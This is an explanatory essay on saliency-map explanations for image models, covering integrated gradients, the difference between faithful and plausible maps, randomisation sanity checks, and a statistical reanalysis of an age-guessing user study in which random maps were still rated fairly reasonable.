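# Why people judge implausible saliency explanations reasonable, and what this means for trust as a measure of explanation quality

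## Saliency maps and what can be wrong with them

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image, meant to show which parts of the image a machine-learning model relied on to produce its answer. Such maps are common in explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to their users. An eye specialist reviewing a model's grading of a retinal scan, for example, can check whether the colour falls on lesions or on something unrelated to the disease. The hope is that she will then trust the model only when its answer has a sound basis.

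In some experiments, participants have judged saliency maps fairly reasonable even when the maps highlighted the background or had no connection to the model. Interpreting these results requires being clear about what a map is and how it can go wrong, because a map can look absurd and still be accurate about the model.

### From a score to a heat map

An image model takes in numbers (the brightness of every pixel, usually in three colour channels) and puts out numbers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study with a typical network. It gives each of twenty kinds of object a score between 0 and 1 for any photograph, and the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind to turn the score into "detected" or "missed". Other models put out a single quantity, such as an estimate of the age of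 the person in a portrait. Neither kind of model gives a reason for its answer, so a high score for "train" could come from the engine, the platform or the rails.

A saliency method is meant to fill that gap by giving each pixel a number for how much it counted towards the output. Software displays these numbers as colours. In the maps of Alqaraawi and colleagues, red marks support for a label and blue marks evidence against it. In one photograph, the network correctly detected a train, and the map shows red along the lines beneath it. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails, but they call this only a possible interpretation. They are right to be cautious, because the map shows only which parts of the image counted, and the viewer has to work out what is there and why it might have mattered.

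### A worked method: integrated gradients

One way to measure how much a pixel contributed to a model's output is to change the pixel slightly and see how much the output changes. This rate of change is the gradient. The gradient can miss a pixel's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it alone determines the output.

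Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any signal. For object recognition they take a completely black picture, to which models give a score near zero. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, brightening all the pixels in step, and collects the gradients on the way. For pixel *i* the result is

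$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the model's output, *x* the image, *x′* the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 (all black) to 1 (the full image). In words, the method averages the pixel's gradient over the whole journey and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled.

A two-pixel image illustrates this. Pixel 1 lies on the object and has brightness 1, pixel 2 lies on the background and has brightness 0.5, and the model is *F* = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₁*x*₂. Its output is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for this image and 0 for the black baseline. At stage *α* of the path from the baseline to the image, the two pixels have the values *α* and 0.5*α*.

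- Pixel 1 has the gradient 0.2 + 0.8*x*₂, which along the path is 0.2 + 0.4*α*. The average is 0.4, and 0.4 × 1 = **0.4**.
- Pixel 2 has the gradient 0.8*x*₁, which along the path is 0.8*α*. The average is again 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.5 = **0.2**.

The two attributions add up to 0.6, the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The plain gradients at the image itself are 0.6 and 0.8, which would have ranked the background pixel first. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral.

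The map assigns a third of the credit to the background. That is correct because this model multiplies the object pixel by the background pixel, so the background affects the score.

The formula gives zero to any pixel as black as the baseline, whatever the model does with it. Bright parts of the picture can therefore show up in the map simply because they are bright, which a casual viewer is unlikely to guess. How a method splits the credit is also partly a matter of convention. If a model outputs the smaller of two pixel values, and the values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the smaller pixel, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. So even when a method works as designed, it is slightly unclear what it means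 for a pixel to have counted.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that are easily confused. The paper is about NLP models, but the distinction also applies to models that classify images. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a saliency map, this depends on how closely the map matches what a person would expect a sensible reason to be. *Faithfulness*, which other researchers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation represents what the model relied on. Four possible maps of one photograph of a train show that neither quality guarantees the other.

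| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The map marks the engine, and the model relied on the engine. | The map marks the engine, but the model relied on the rails. |
| **Implausible** | The map marks the rails, and the model relied on the rails. | The map marks a patch of sky, but the model relied on the engine. |

The map that correctly marks the rails causes the most trouble, because a viewer who expects the engine to be highlighted will tend to think the map is broken, when it accurately shows what a bad model relies on. It is also the most useful of the four, since it shows that the model may miss a train whose rails are out of view and detect one wherever something resembles a rail. Alqaraawi and colleagues show what looks like an example of the second error, a photograph without a train in which the model apparently treated edges near the bottom as track. The best-known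 demonstration of this kind used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

Reliance on the background is not always a fault. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and their map marks parts of the leaf as well as the butterfly. The setting is some evidence about the animal. A test that scores maps by how much of the colour falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object would give this map a lower score, even though the map may be accurate.

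A random map, which a program generates without using the model or the content of the image, may look much like the rails map because both highlight something other than the object. The difference appears when the model changes. Suppose the weights in the two-pixel example were 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. The output would be 0.75, and integrated gradients would give 0.725 to the object and 0.025 to the background, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. The attributions change because they depend on the model. A random map might give 0.1 and 0.5, but it would be equally likely to give those numbers for either model, or for no model. It contains no information about the model, even if its colour happens to fall on the rails.

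A viewer cannot make this distinction from a single picture, and specialists have trouble with it as well. Sundararajan and colleagues write that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, which is why they argued from axioms. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) deliberately created a mixed case in the age-guessing experiment in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. They displayed one model's predictions beside maps from a second model, which they had trained to rely on background brightness. Such a spurious-model map may be perfectly faithful to the second model, but it is wrong as an explanation of the prediction displayed beside it.

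Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasons. They also conclude that people's opinions of an explanation can measure its plausibility but not its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

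An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because they would believe the model when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

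Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. They cannot directly observe the basis for a network's decision, so they use substitutes. They may blot out the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the score falls, or build artificial data in which they know where the decisive feature lies. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that these two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. On this view, the four cells of the table are extreme cases with a continuous range between them.

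### Scrambling the model

Nobody would knowingly give a clinician a random map, but there is evidence that such maps exist outside psychology experiments. In the model-randomisation test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks, the numbers that hold everything a network has learned, with random ones. They worked from the output layer down to the input and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A network with scrambled weights recognises nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot have been showing what the trained network had learned.

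Guided Backpropagation failed this test. It computes gradients but discards the negative ones on the way back through the network, and its maps barely changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies that map by GradCAM's, also failed. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM on its own, which works from the last convolutional layer.

Integrated gradients came out in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of a large image network were randomized. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained largely because the formula multiplies by pixel brightness, which reproduces the image in the map whatever the gradients are. Many displays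 show only the size of each attribution, so viewers see the outline but not the change in signs.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods with an edge detector, an image-processing tool that traces sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. The results look very similar. Edges tend to lie where objects are, so an edge map follows the bird's outline, and a viewer who already expects the model to have used the bird will take the map as confirmation. This uninformative map belongs in the plausible but unfaithful cell of the table. It is harder to spot than the random maps that experimenters draw, because those miss the face.

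Later work has limited what the test can show but has not refuted it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a version with specially built images in which one known object determines the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that even a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are scrambled. If a network's lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers cannot use the lake, whether they are trained or scrambled, so a faithful map will leave it blank in both cases. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the scrambling test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on a test that covers parts of the image.

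Their other objection matters more for random maps. A standard measure of how alike two pictures look, structural similarity, contains for each pair of matching patches *A* and *B* the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the patches, the other *σ* terms are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. The test then registers a large change and counts it in the method's favour. A method that drew a fresh random map every time would pass with an excellent mark. The test catches methods that draw the same picture for every model, and it is blind to methods that draw arbitrary pictures.

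*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the lake argument, even "necessary" seems too strong if it means that a map must change by more than some fixed amount. A map that does not change at all is still suspicious, and new methods still produce such maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) presents one such method, SplitLRP. After the weights in a network's last three layers were replaced with random numbers, the method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some of that similarity may be legitimate, but it is hard to see how a map can explain why the network chose one label over another if it hardly changes when the layers that make that choice are randomised.

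### "Reasonable", and trust

A person who calls a saliency map reasonable may mean that she can easily tell which areas it marks, that it marks the areas she would look at herself, or that she believes the model relied on those areas. Her answers can differ for the same map. A viewer might find the rails map easy to read and be sure that the model relies on the rails, but think this a silly way to recognise a train. If she were asked for a single rating, she could justify either a high or a low one.

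Only the last of the three meanings concerns faithfulness, and it is a belief the viewer cannot check. Questionnaires do not always separate the meanings. Chu and colleagues used a single item, answered on a seven-point scale, to ask both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable.

"Trust" can also mean different things. *Stated trust* is the trust people report, usually on a rating scale. *Agreement* is how close a person's final answer is to the model's. *Warranted trust* is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

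According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, researchers most often use self-reports to measure trust. Agreement with the system is a common behavioural substitute, but either measure can change without the other. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) regard trust as an attitude that influences reliance, a behaviour, but doesn't determine it. They cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether someone follows advice.

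Neither measure shows by itself whether trust is warranted. A person who copies all of a model's answers agrees with it perfectly, even when it is wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust as warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Trust that comes from an attractive interface fails this condition even if the model is good. The paper also counts warranted distrust as a proper aim of explanation, since a user who distrusts a bad model for the right reason can act on what she has learned.

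This is the basis for the expectation behind much of explainable AI. Chu and colleagues describe the field as assuming that explanations should raise trust when they indicate that the model used relevant features, and lower it when they indicate that the model used noise or irrelevant ones. A map that correctly marks the rails should lower trust because it is direct evidence against the model. The effect of a random map depends on the viewer. Someone who takes it at face value should trust the model less, while someone who realizes the map is uninformative has no reason to change her mind about the model. But she also misses the reassurance that a good map would have given her. In an experiment, people who see the bad map should therefore trust the model less, on average, than people who see a good one.

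## The age-guessing experiment with random maps

Chu and colleagues tested this expectation with 1,058 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant looked at photographs of faces and guessed the people's ages. Most participants also saw a model's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. The maps ranged from good to meaningless, but the predictions always came from the same model, so if the guesses of people with bad maps were further from the predictions than those of people with good maps, the maps would have to be the reason.

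### Three kinds of map, one model

Guessing ages suits such a test because people and models are both only moderately good at it and often disagree, so participants regularly have to decide how far to follow the model. The photographs came from APPA-REAL, a collection of 7,591 portraits labelled with the sitters' true ages. The researchers sampled evenly across all ages and balanced the set so that the model had been more accurate than earlier human guessers on half of the images and less accurate on the other half. The model's average error was 5.24 years on the collection's test images but 8.5 years in the experiment, because the even sampling brought in more old faces, where errors are larger.

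Each participant was in one group and made about ten guesses. One group guessed unaided, and one saw only the model's prediction. Three more groups saw the prediction with a saliency map, which was strong for one group, from a spurious model for another, and random for the third. Other groups saw the model presented in different ways.

The strong maps came from the model that made the predictions. The researchers computed them with integrated gradients and displayed the size of each attribution but not its sign. The maps mostly marked the area around the eyes, then lines anywhere on the face, then the mouth and nose. A person guessing someone's age would look in much the same places.

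To train the model behind the spurious-model maps, the researchers multiplied the brightness of everything outside the face by a factor that rose linearly with the person's age, from 0.25 at age 0 to 5 at age 100. This made the background behind a twenty-year-old 1.2 times as bright, and the background behind an eighty-year-old about four times as bright. The model learned to use this cue well, with an average error of only 4.58 years on the altered photographs. Its maps were less absurd than its training would suggest, because they often marked the face as well as the background, and a viewer who saw red around the eyes could easily overlook the red in the background.

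For the random map, a program chose an anchor point near the border of the photograph and scattered 50 points in a window around it. It placed a two-dimensional Gaussian (a round smudge that fades towards its edge) on each point, then combined the smudges into one blotch, coloured on the same scale as the real maps. The name "random" is slightly misleading, because the procedure kept the colour away from the face. A blotch placed anywhere at random would sometimes have covered an eye and looked sensible.

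Before they started, participants read a description of the model's performance and a short guide to the maps. The task page also asked them to consider the explanation when guessing. The best guessers received double pay, which gave participants a reason to use whatever seemed to help.

### Measuring agreement in years

Chu and colleagues measured what they call trust by the gap between a participant's guess and the model's prediction, with a smaller gap counting as more trust. If the model predicts 40 and the participant guesses 43, the gap is three years. This measures agreement, so someone who would have guessed 43 anyway gets the same score as someone who first thought 55 and then moved toward the model's prediction.

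A more recent experiment, in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), uses a similar task but separates chance agreement with the AI from the AI's influence. Participants state the probability that the person in a photograph is over 21, then see an AI prediction and may revise their answer. The revision shows how much the prediction moved them. Either answer can decide their bonus, so they have reason to take both seriously. Chu and colleagues had one group guess both before and after seeing the prediction, but the groups with maps guessed only once. Random assignment should make chance agreement about equally common across the map groups, so it does not favour one kind of map, but it adds noise that makes a real effect harder to find.

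To reduce other noise, they fitted a regression to the gaps:

$$\text{gap} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{age}}\cdot\text{age} + z_{\text{person}} + z_{\text{image}} + \varepsilon$$

The term of interest is *β*_group, the difference between a group's gap and the gap of the people who saw only the prediction. The age term accounts for older faces being harder to judge. The two *z* terms account for people who habitually ignore advice and for unusually difficult photographs, and *ε* is the residual.

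### The results

In the table, the brackets hold 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Group | Mean error, in years | Gap from the model, compared with prediction only | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | baseline | – |
| Prediction and strong map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
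| Prediction and spurious-model map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's prediction clearly helped people, reducing their average error from 10.0 years to 8.4, about the same as the model's. Adding a map changed little. The group shown the strong map had an average error of 8.0 years, but so did a group that saw no map and was instead shown the model as a cartoon robot called Pat, with the remark that Pat "isn't perfect". A picture of a robot contains no information about how a model judges age, so the strong map's result is weak evidence that strong maps help.

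Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, suggests a reason why even the good maps did not improve the guesses. People presumably know where to look on a face but lack a way to turn wrinkles into a number. This is plausible, but one result does not fit it well. Chu and colleagues tallied the red regions in 200 maps by hand and gave one group a written summary of where the model tends to look, without any predictions. In the regression, this group's errors were significantly smaller than those of the unaided group, by 1.2 years (interval 0.4 to 2.0). People who saw the strong maps without predictions improved by 0.5 years, which was not significant. Taken at face value, written advice about where to look did help. However, the intervals for the two groups overlap a good deal, so the written summary may not have been better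 than the maps.

The regression on agreement estimates a baseline gap of 3.7 years (2.5 to 4.5). Strong maps reduced the gap by 0.4 years, and each faulty kind increased it by 0.5 years. These differences were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant, and neither were the differences between kinds of map. Chu and colleagues call the quality of the explanations "unimportant" in their conclusion.

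The 3.7 years is the intercept, which in the equation as written is the estimated gap between participants and the model for a face of age zero, and the gap grows with age. An intercept can be far from the average. In the matching regression for errors, the intercept is 5.9 years, although the unaided group's average error was 10.0. The typical gap between participants and the model was therefore probably larger than 3.7 years. Chu and colleagues note that the most extreme effects within their intervals would amount to 30 to 40 per cent of the intercept, but they would be a smaller share of the typical gap.

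### "Not significant" and "no difference"

A significance test assumes that the maps have no effect and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If this would happen more than 5 times in 100, researchers usually call the difference not significant. A result can be non-significant because the maps have no effect or because the experiment was too imprecise to detect one.

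The interval for the random map runs from −0.3 to 1.5 years. The true effect could therefore be zero, or a random map could move people's guesses 1.5 years further from the model's, a large change beside a baseline of 3.7. Supporting the claim that quality makes no difference would take an equivalence test, in which a researcher names the smallest effect that matters and shows that the whole interval lies within that limit. One year is a natural limit here, since Chu and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of that size. All three intervals go beyond it, to −1.1 for the strong map, 1.2 for the spurious-model map and 1.5 for the random one. By that standard, the faulty maps may have had an effect large enough to matter.

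The study was also less sensitive than its plan suggests. The researchers calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group, and they collected about 827. The standard formula gives a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference with that many guesses if each comes from a different person. But about 83 people per group made ten guesses each. Ten guesses from one person provide less information than ten from ten people, because someone who dislikes advice from computers will dislike it for all ten faces.

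The published intervals are therefore wider than the plan implies. Their widths suggest that the chance of detecting a true one-year change in agreement was about 60 to 75 per cent. This is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result Chu and colleagues report, and it leaves out their correction for multiple tests, which lowers the chance further.

Most of these comparisons are with people who saw no map, but the expectation behind explainable AI is about the difference between good and bad maps, which is larger here. People with strong maps were 0.4 years closer to the model than the baseline, and people with random maps were 0.5 years further away, a gap of 0.9 years. If the groups were about equally variable, the interval around this gap would run from roughly 0 to 1.8 years (again calculated from the published figures), so the data would fit a difference of 1.8 years about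 as well as no difference. The researchers are right that the gap isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but that doesn't show that people responded to both kinds of map in the same way.

The errors are better evidence for the researchers' reading. The average error rose as map quality fell, from 8.0 years with strong maps to 8.5 and then 8.7, but it was also 8.0 years in another group that saw random maps without the description of the model's performance. A solid effect of map quality should not disappear when that description is removed.

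Papers in this field often treat "not significant" as "no difference". *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compares written explanations of a prediction with explanations written for a different case. Judgements were correct 45.0 per cent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with a real one and 45.8 per cent with a mismatched one, and the paper calls the three conditions "indistinguishable" on accuracy. But the interval for the odds ratio comparing real explanations with none runs from 0.68 to 2.28, so real explanations might have more than doubled the odds of a correct judgement, or cut them by about a third.

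### Did people find the maps reasonable?

At the end of the task, participants answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7: "How easy to understand were the AI's explanations? Did the explanations seem reasonable?" Random maps averaged 4.71, above the midpoint of 4. Chu and colleagues take this to mean that most participants found the explanations reasonable even when they obviously did not focus on faces.

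That conclusion is shaky because the item combines two questions. A participant might rate a red blotch in the corner of a photograph 6 for being easy to understand and 2 for being reasonable, then answer 4 or 5. The strong maps, with their scattered spots around the eyes and mouth, could be harder to read but more sensible. If many people combined the two judgments this way, the item would make random maps look more reasonable than people thought they were and hide part of the difference between good and bad maps. It is impossible to tell from the averages how many people did this.

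Even with this flaw, the ratings probably did differ. The gap between strong and random maps is 0.66 points, and the text of the paper gives no significance test for it. With about 83 people in each group, a gap of that size passes an ordinary 5 per cent test, without correction for multiple comparisons, if the standard deviation of the answers is below about 2.2:

$$\frac{0.66}{1.96\sqrt{2/83}} \approx 2.2$$

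This calculation uses the published averages, and the true standard deviation is unknown. But answers spread evenly over all seven options would have a standard deviation of 2.0, and to exceed 2.2 they would have to cluster at the two ends of the scale. So people probably did rate the random maps lower. The evidence that they rated the spurious-model maps lower is weaker. Those maps scored 0.32 points below the strong ones, a gap that would pass the same test only if the standard deviation were below about 1.05, which would mean that people hardly disagreed.

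Participants marked a meaningless map down by about two-thirds of a point but still placed it in the upper half of the scale. Chu and colleagues say that participants rated the explanations similarly regardless of their quality, which understates the difference. The result is still surprising, but the design may partly explain it, because each participant saw only one kind of map. Someone who had seen only blotches could not know how a better map would look, and may have assumed that explanations from an AI are like this. Participants might have rated the same maps very differently if they had seen them side by side.

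When asked how they had used the prediction, some participants wrote comments that showed they had noticed the problem. One person in the random-map group gave the model little weight because it seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations". Another thought it had done "a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct. In the spurious-model group, one person described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another considered the colour on each photograph only when it fell close to something relevant, such as the neck or the skin under the eyes.

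It is hard to tell how common such thoughts were, because many people in the random-map group wrote only about how accurate the predictions seemed, and few in the spurious-model group explicitly mentioned the maps' influence. Chu and colleagues also sorted the answers of the 75 best guessers in the whole experiment, but none of their categories concerns the maps. Of these guessers, 28.2 per cent started from the prediction, 21.8 per cent formed their own guess and adjusted it, and 10.3 per cent ignored the model. Another 9.0 per cent used the prediction when it seemed reasonable and otherwise trusted themselves.

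People also spent little time on each face, averaging 5.2 seconds with the prediction alone and 5.9 seconds with a strong map. If the map accounts for the difference, it added less than a second. Participants were told to consider the map, but this did not guarantee that they would, and an explanation that people barely look at cannot affect their trust much, whether it is good or bad.

### Was it sensible to follow the model anyway?

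The participant who disliked the map but "sort of went with it" may have been right to do so. The model's average error was 8.5 years, and people's unaided error was 10.0, so anyone who copied the model's predictions would have done better than the average unaided guesser. Participants had also read about the model's performance. A random map is not evidence that the model is inaccurate, so a participant's staying close to the model's answers does not show that the map deceived her.

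A spurious-model map, by contrast, looks like evidence about the model. A viewer who believes it should conclude that the model bases its age estimates partly on the wall behind the face. She would then have good reason to worry about photographs with other backgrounds. Chu and colleagues had this kind of case in mind, where a model may be accurate overall but still behave in undesirable ways that an explanation could expose. But for the ten faces in front of her, the model's known accuracy is still the better guide. She could follow its predictions in the experiment and still refuse to let it check passports, and the gap between her guesses and the model's would not measure that distrust.

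Chu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that faulty maps did not significantly reduce agreement even where the model's predictions were poor, and infer that participants were not simply learning to trust the model from its good predictions. This is only a partial answer, because a participant deciding about a face does not yet know whether the prediction is poor. The random map does not help her find out, since the program draws the same kind of blotch beside good and bad predictions. If she follows the model because it is usually close, she will also follow it when it is wrong.

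The estimates for poor predictions are also less reassuring than the summary suggests. Chu and colleagues grouped the guesses by whether the person's error and the model's error were each above or below the overall average of 8.65 years. In the 1,802 cases where the person was accurate and the model was not, random maps increased the gap by 1.0 year, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.4 that excludes zero. In the 2,812 cases where both were inaccurate, the increase was 1.4 years (−0.2 to 2.6). Spurious-model maps increased the gap by 0.7 and 1.0 years, respectively. Where both person and model were accurate, neither faulty map made any noticeable difference. One would expect this pattern if a bad map made people a little more willing to reject a prediction that already looked wrong.

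None of these increases was significant after the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. The correction is appropriate because the detailed results contain twenty such estimates (five groups with maps, each in four sets of cases). At the uncorrected threshold, about one in twenty will look significant by chance, and exactly one of these estimates was significant at that threshold.

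Both readings share a further problem with these four sets. Whether a case counts as "person accurate" depends on the participant's final guess, which the map may have influenced. If a random map leads some people to ignore a bad prediction and guess close to the true age, their guesses move into the set where the person was accurate and the model was not. With a different map, the same people's guesses would have been in another set. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that the groups compared within each set are alike. Dividing the faces only by the model's error would have avoided this, since no map could change that error.

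Results from two groups that saw faulty maps without any description of the model's performance address the objection better. Chu and colleagues expected the maps to matter more in these groups, because participants had to form their own opinion of the model. The gap rose by 0.3 years with spurious-model maps (−0.5 to 1.0) and by 0.4 years with random ones (−0.5 to 1.0), much the same as before. When both the person and the model were inaccurate, people in these groups tended to agree with the model more than those who had read the description. The researchers suggest that the description may have made people more aware that the model could be wrong.

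These two groups have no proper baseline, because nobody saw the prediction alone without the description. Their results therefore mix the effect of the map with the effect of leaving out the accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found that people doing another task followed predictions more often when they read any accuracy figure, even one of 50 per cent. If the same holds for faces, leaving out the figure should by itself have widened the gap. The maps' own contribution would then be smaller than 0.3 or 0.4 years, which would support the view that the faulty maps had little effect.

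### Random highlighting in other experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with the same task and the same three kinds of map. The closest earlier test, by Lai and Tan, used text. Participants on Mechanical Turk read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or fake. Without help, they were right 51.1 per cent of the time, about chance, while the model was right 87 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the model's prediction with the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in shades of blue, and others saw the prediction with ten words highlighted at random.

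Random highlighting made people follow the model more often than they did with the prediction alone, but real highlighting had a stronger effect. People agreed with the model 78.7 per cent of the time with real highlighting and 73.4 per cent with random highlighting (p < 0.001), so the quality of the highlighting mattered in this experiment. As in the age study, each participant gave many answers (twenty each from 80 people per group). Treating all 1,600 answers per group as independent would give roughly this p-value, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than it looks.

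The results of the two experiments are more alike than their conclusions. In both, people's answers were closest to the model's when they had a real explanation and further away when they had a random one. But compared with no explanation, random highlighting raised agreement with the model for hotel reviews, while random maps, if anything, lowered it for faces. The tasks may account for this difference. Most people don't know how to recognise a fake review, so they may assume the system had a good reason to highlight those ten words. With faces, everybody has some idea of how to judge age and can see that the corner of the photograph doesn't help. Chu and colleagues chose faces partly because people in the review study did so much worse than the model.

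Among image studies, *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) is the most similar to the age study, and it did find an effect of quality. Its 209 participants judged whether people in pictures were obese or drowsy, with help from a model. To produce two kinds of heat map, the researchers trained some models on pictures with the background removed and others on pictures with the background left in, which led the second group to rely on irrelevant areas. Separate raters scored how well they could interpret the model's decision from the maps. In the drowsiness task, which people found harder, participants trusted the model more when the maps were easier to interpret. Merely showing a heat map lowered trust in that task.

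The study by Maehigashi and colleagues differs from the age study in two obvious ways. They repeatedly asked participants how reliable, competent or comfortable the model seemed, so they measured stated trust, which may respond to a map when agreement does not. Their good and bad maps also came from different models, whose answers participants saw along with the maps. The analysis adjusts for how often the model was right, but it cannot separate the explanation's effect from the model's as cleanly as Chu and colleagues did by keeping the predictions the same.

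Müller places the age study in a small group of experiments in which the quality of saliency maps had little effect on how well people performed. The review leaves out self-reported trust, so it has no bearing on the ratings, but it does show that the effect of map quality depends on the task. When people had to name an object from a small marked segment of an image, they did better with segments chosen by a real saliency method than with random ones. Real maps also worked better than random regions for teaching people to tell similar categories apart. In both tasks, people needed to know where the relevant part of the image was, which a random map doesn't show, whereas in the age study they could find the eyes in a portrait without help.

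Müller also suggests that the effect of quality may be real but weak, and hidden by larger sources of variation such as how ambiguous the images are. An experiment with 320 participants offers some support for this. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues showed people explanations for examples on which human raters agreed about the correct label and for examples on which they did not. The clear examples helped people to spot highly implausible explanations, and trust then fell. Ages are seldom this clear. Unaided guesses in the study by Chu and colleagues were off by ten years on average, so a participant who doubted the model because of its map often had little reason to be more confident in her own guess.

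## Placebo explanations and misleading explanations

The random blotches in the age experiment contained no information about the model, and they looked out of place. Other worthless explanations are harder to recognise. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information, such as a note under a photograph of a train that reads "The model detected a train because its calculations indicated one." A misleading explanation is a believable but false account of why the model answered as it did, such as attributing the answer to the engine when the model relied on the rails.

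Placebo and misleading explanations might both raise trust, but in different ways. A placebo tells the reader nothing beyond the answer itself, so if trust rises, being given any reason at all seems to be enough. A misleading explanation gives the reader a false reason that would justify trust if it were true. Researchers studying placebos should therefore compare them with real explanations as well as with no explanation, and those studying misleading explanations should find out what people would think of the model if they knew how it worked.

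A random map is as uninformative as a placebo, but it can also mislead people by suggesting something unfavorable about the model. Evidence that empty or false reasons reassure people may therefore not apply to random maps.

### Empty reasons

Research on placebo explanations began with a social psychology experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published in 1978. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) modelled their study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, on it. In the 1978 experiment, a researcher with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked each of 120 people approaching a library's copying machine for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, or "because I'm in a rush". For five pages, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason,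 93 per cent if given the empty reason and 94 per cent if given the real one.

Three wordings and two sizes of request make six groups, so each of these percentages comes from about 20 people if the groups were equal. That is enough to suggest that the empty reason helped, but not that it helped exactly as much as the real one. Doing a small favour is also very different from trusting a model. Letting someone copy five pages takes a minute or two, and you don't need to judge that person's competence to do it. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk application to match the small favour, and left open whether an empty reason would work for high-risk decisions such as medical ones.

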